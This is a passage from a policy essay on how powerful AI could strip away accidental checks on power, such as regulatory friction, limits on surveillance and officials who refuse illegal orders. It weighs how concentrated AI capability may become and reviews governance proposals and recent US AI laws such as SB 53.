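In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler expects people to use AI to make regulation less of a restraint. AI could design products to comply with regulations from the start and fill in the government's forms. Some innovations would fall outside existing rules. For others, AI systems with information on every country's laws could find a place where the work was legal. Drexler warns that "Obstacles to achievement have also blocked folly." He says people must therefore choose their goals more wisely, but he does not explain which obstacles they should keep or who should choose.

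Different ways of getting round regulation have very different consequences. If AI helps a company design a safer product and prove that it meets the standard, the public keeps its protection and gets the product sooner. If the company moves the work to a country with no standard, the public may lose the protection even though nobody voted to abolish it.

A useful test is whether removing an obstacle would take away someone's chance to find out what is happening or to refuse. If not, the obstacle is probably waste. The table applies this test to a few examples, which are not Drexler's.

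| Obstacle | Whom it protects | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the same facts into six different forms | Nobody | Nothing needs to |
| Months of hearings about a power line | Neighbours who may object | A faster hearing that still gives them time and help to study the plan |
| The number of officers it takes to follow one suspect | Everyone the police have no good reason to follow | A legal limit on how many people the police may track |
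| A president's need for officials to carry out orders | People whom an illegal order would harm | A second approval from a judge, or AI that refuses illegal orders |

Nobody designed the obstacles in the last two rows as protections, so they are easy to mistake for waste. In a 2012 case about police tracking a car by GPS, US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, privacy had depended mainly on how hard it was to watch people. If it takes ten officers to follow one person around the clock, a force of 10,000 can follow at most 1,000 people at once, whatever the law allows. AI could remove that limit without any change in police powers.

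Replacing whole organisations carries a similar risk. Customers of a company that makes plastic cases have little reason to care how it runs its factory. But if a tax office replaced its staff with AI, it would still send the same letters, and the public might not notice that nobody was left who could refuse to investigate the president's critics.

Keeping every obstacle would also do harm. Winter and Bullock write that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheaper reactors could have prevented. Delay would do more harm in a hypercapable world, because each year of waiting would postpone more medicines and more clean energy. That is a reason to replace accidental safeguards with faster, deliberate ones before AI removes the old ones.

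### Who would hold the capacity?

All these dangers depend on how many people and organisations have hypercapability. Drexler's definition leaves this open, and the evidence points both ways.

Very few companies can build the best AI. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposal to make developers of the most advanced systems report to the US government would have applied to only about five companies. Hadshar notes that AI companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, so fewer people may have the best AI than one would guess from the products on sale.

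AI capabilities spread quickly beyond the companies that first develop them. Companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these have tended to trail the best closed models by months rather than years. The price of a given level of performance is also falling, because computing is getting cheaper and developers need less of it. If that price fell tenfold a year, work that costs $1 million today would cost $100,000 in a year and $10,000 in two.

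The share of world output one company could gain depends heavily on how soon others match its growth. Hadshar notes that no company now earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Suppose one reached 1 per cent and then doubled its production every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year. It would produce half of everything after about seven years and 99 per cent after about fourteen. If everyone else also began doubling their production every year, but three years later, the company's share would stop rising at about 7 per cent. If they began three months later, it would stop at 1.2 per cent.

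A gap of only a few months between models is therefore encouraging, but to start doubling its output, the rest of the world would also need chips, robots and energy, which can't be downloaded. If two countries had the same model but one had a thousand times as many chips, that country could run a thousand times as many AI workers. Downloadable models spread expertise much better than production. They could help a citizen check a government's claims, but would not help much against its automated army. Terrorists can also download them as easily as newspapers can, and new ones will stop appearing if the few companies that publish them decide to keep them private.

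### Restoring the restraints

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose keeping ordinary people economically useful by building technologies that add to what people can do instead of replacing them. They also propose developing safety technology that would prevent disasters without putting a few people in charge of AI, and bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful. The plan assumes that a person working with AI will continue to do better than AI alone. If that stops being true, companies that keep human workers will lose to those that don't, and people would need to own a share of the machines instead of relying on their work for income. That ownership lasts only as long as the state enforces it, so it depends on the government remaining answerable to its people.

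Better monitoring is another possible safeguard, but it is also dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the same surveillance could help a dictator find dissidents or a democracy find people plotting a coup. Structured transparency could limit what those doing the monitoring learn, provided that somebody outside the government holds one of the keys. Monitoring the powerful may be more useful. If a court and an opposition party could both inspect a record of every order given to the government's AI systems, they could partly replace the check once provided by officials who might leak an illegal order to the press. This works only if the government cannot revoke their access.

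Winter and Bullock focus on preparing governments. Under the approach they call radical optionality, a government would avoid strict rules on AI for now but quickly build the knowledge and staff to regulate it well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years and that nobody knows exactly how. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build. If building that capacity takes four years and clear signs of danger appear only two years before the danger itself, a government that waits for the signs will be two years late.

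Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give governments more information about AI. AI companies would report on their models to a government office and publish what they safely could. Public agencies would test the models, and the law would protect employees who raised concerns. Governments would pay enough to hire people who could understand the results. Winter and Bullock think that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth trying, and that governments should commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. That goes too far, because skilled staff and political attention are limited, and using them on a useless measure leaves less for useful ones.

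They take seriously the objection that a more capable government could abuse its power. In April 2026 they pointed to a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, writing that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their plan and prefer measures that help a government protect people without making it better at threatening them, such as a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

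Governments need to be able to act in time on what they learn. Winter and Bullock suggest that legislatures pass rules in advance that take effect only when a certain condition is met. For example, a parliament could decide now that once robots make up a tenth of the armed forces, nobody may use them inside the country without a judge's approval. Such a rule would be much easier to pass while the army still consisted of people.

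New AI laws in the United States mostly address speed and secrecy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws could give outsiders earlier warning of an accident, but they regulate companies and don't limit how a government uses its own AI. They also would not detect a slow loss of influence, because it produces no incident to report.

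SB 53 also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock note that it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such risks. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which could include risk assessment. If they succeed, there will be no employees left for this provision to protect.
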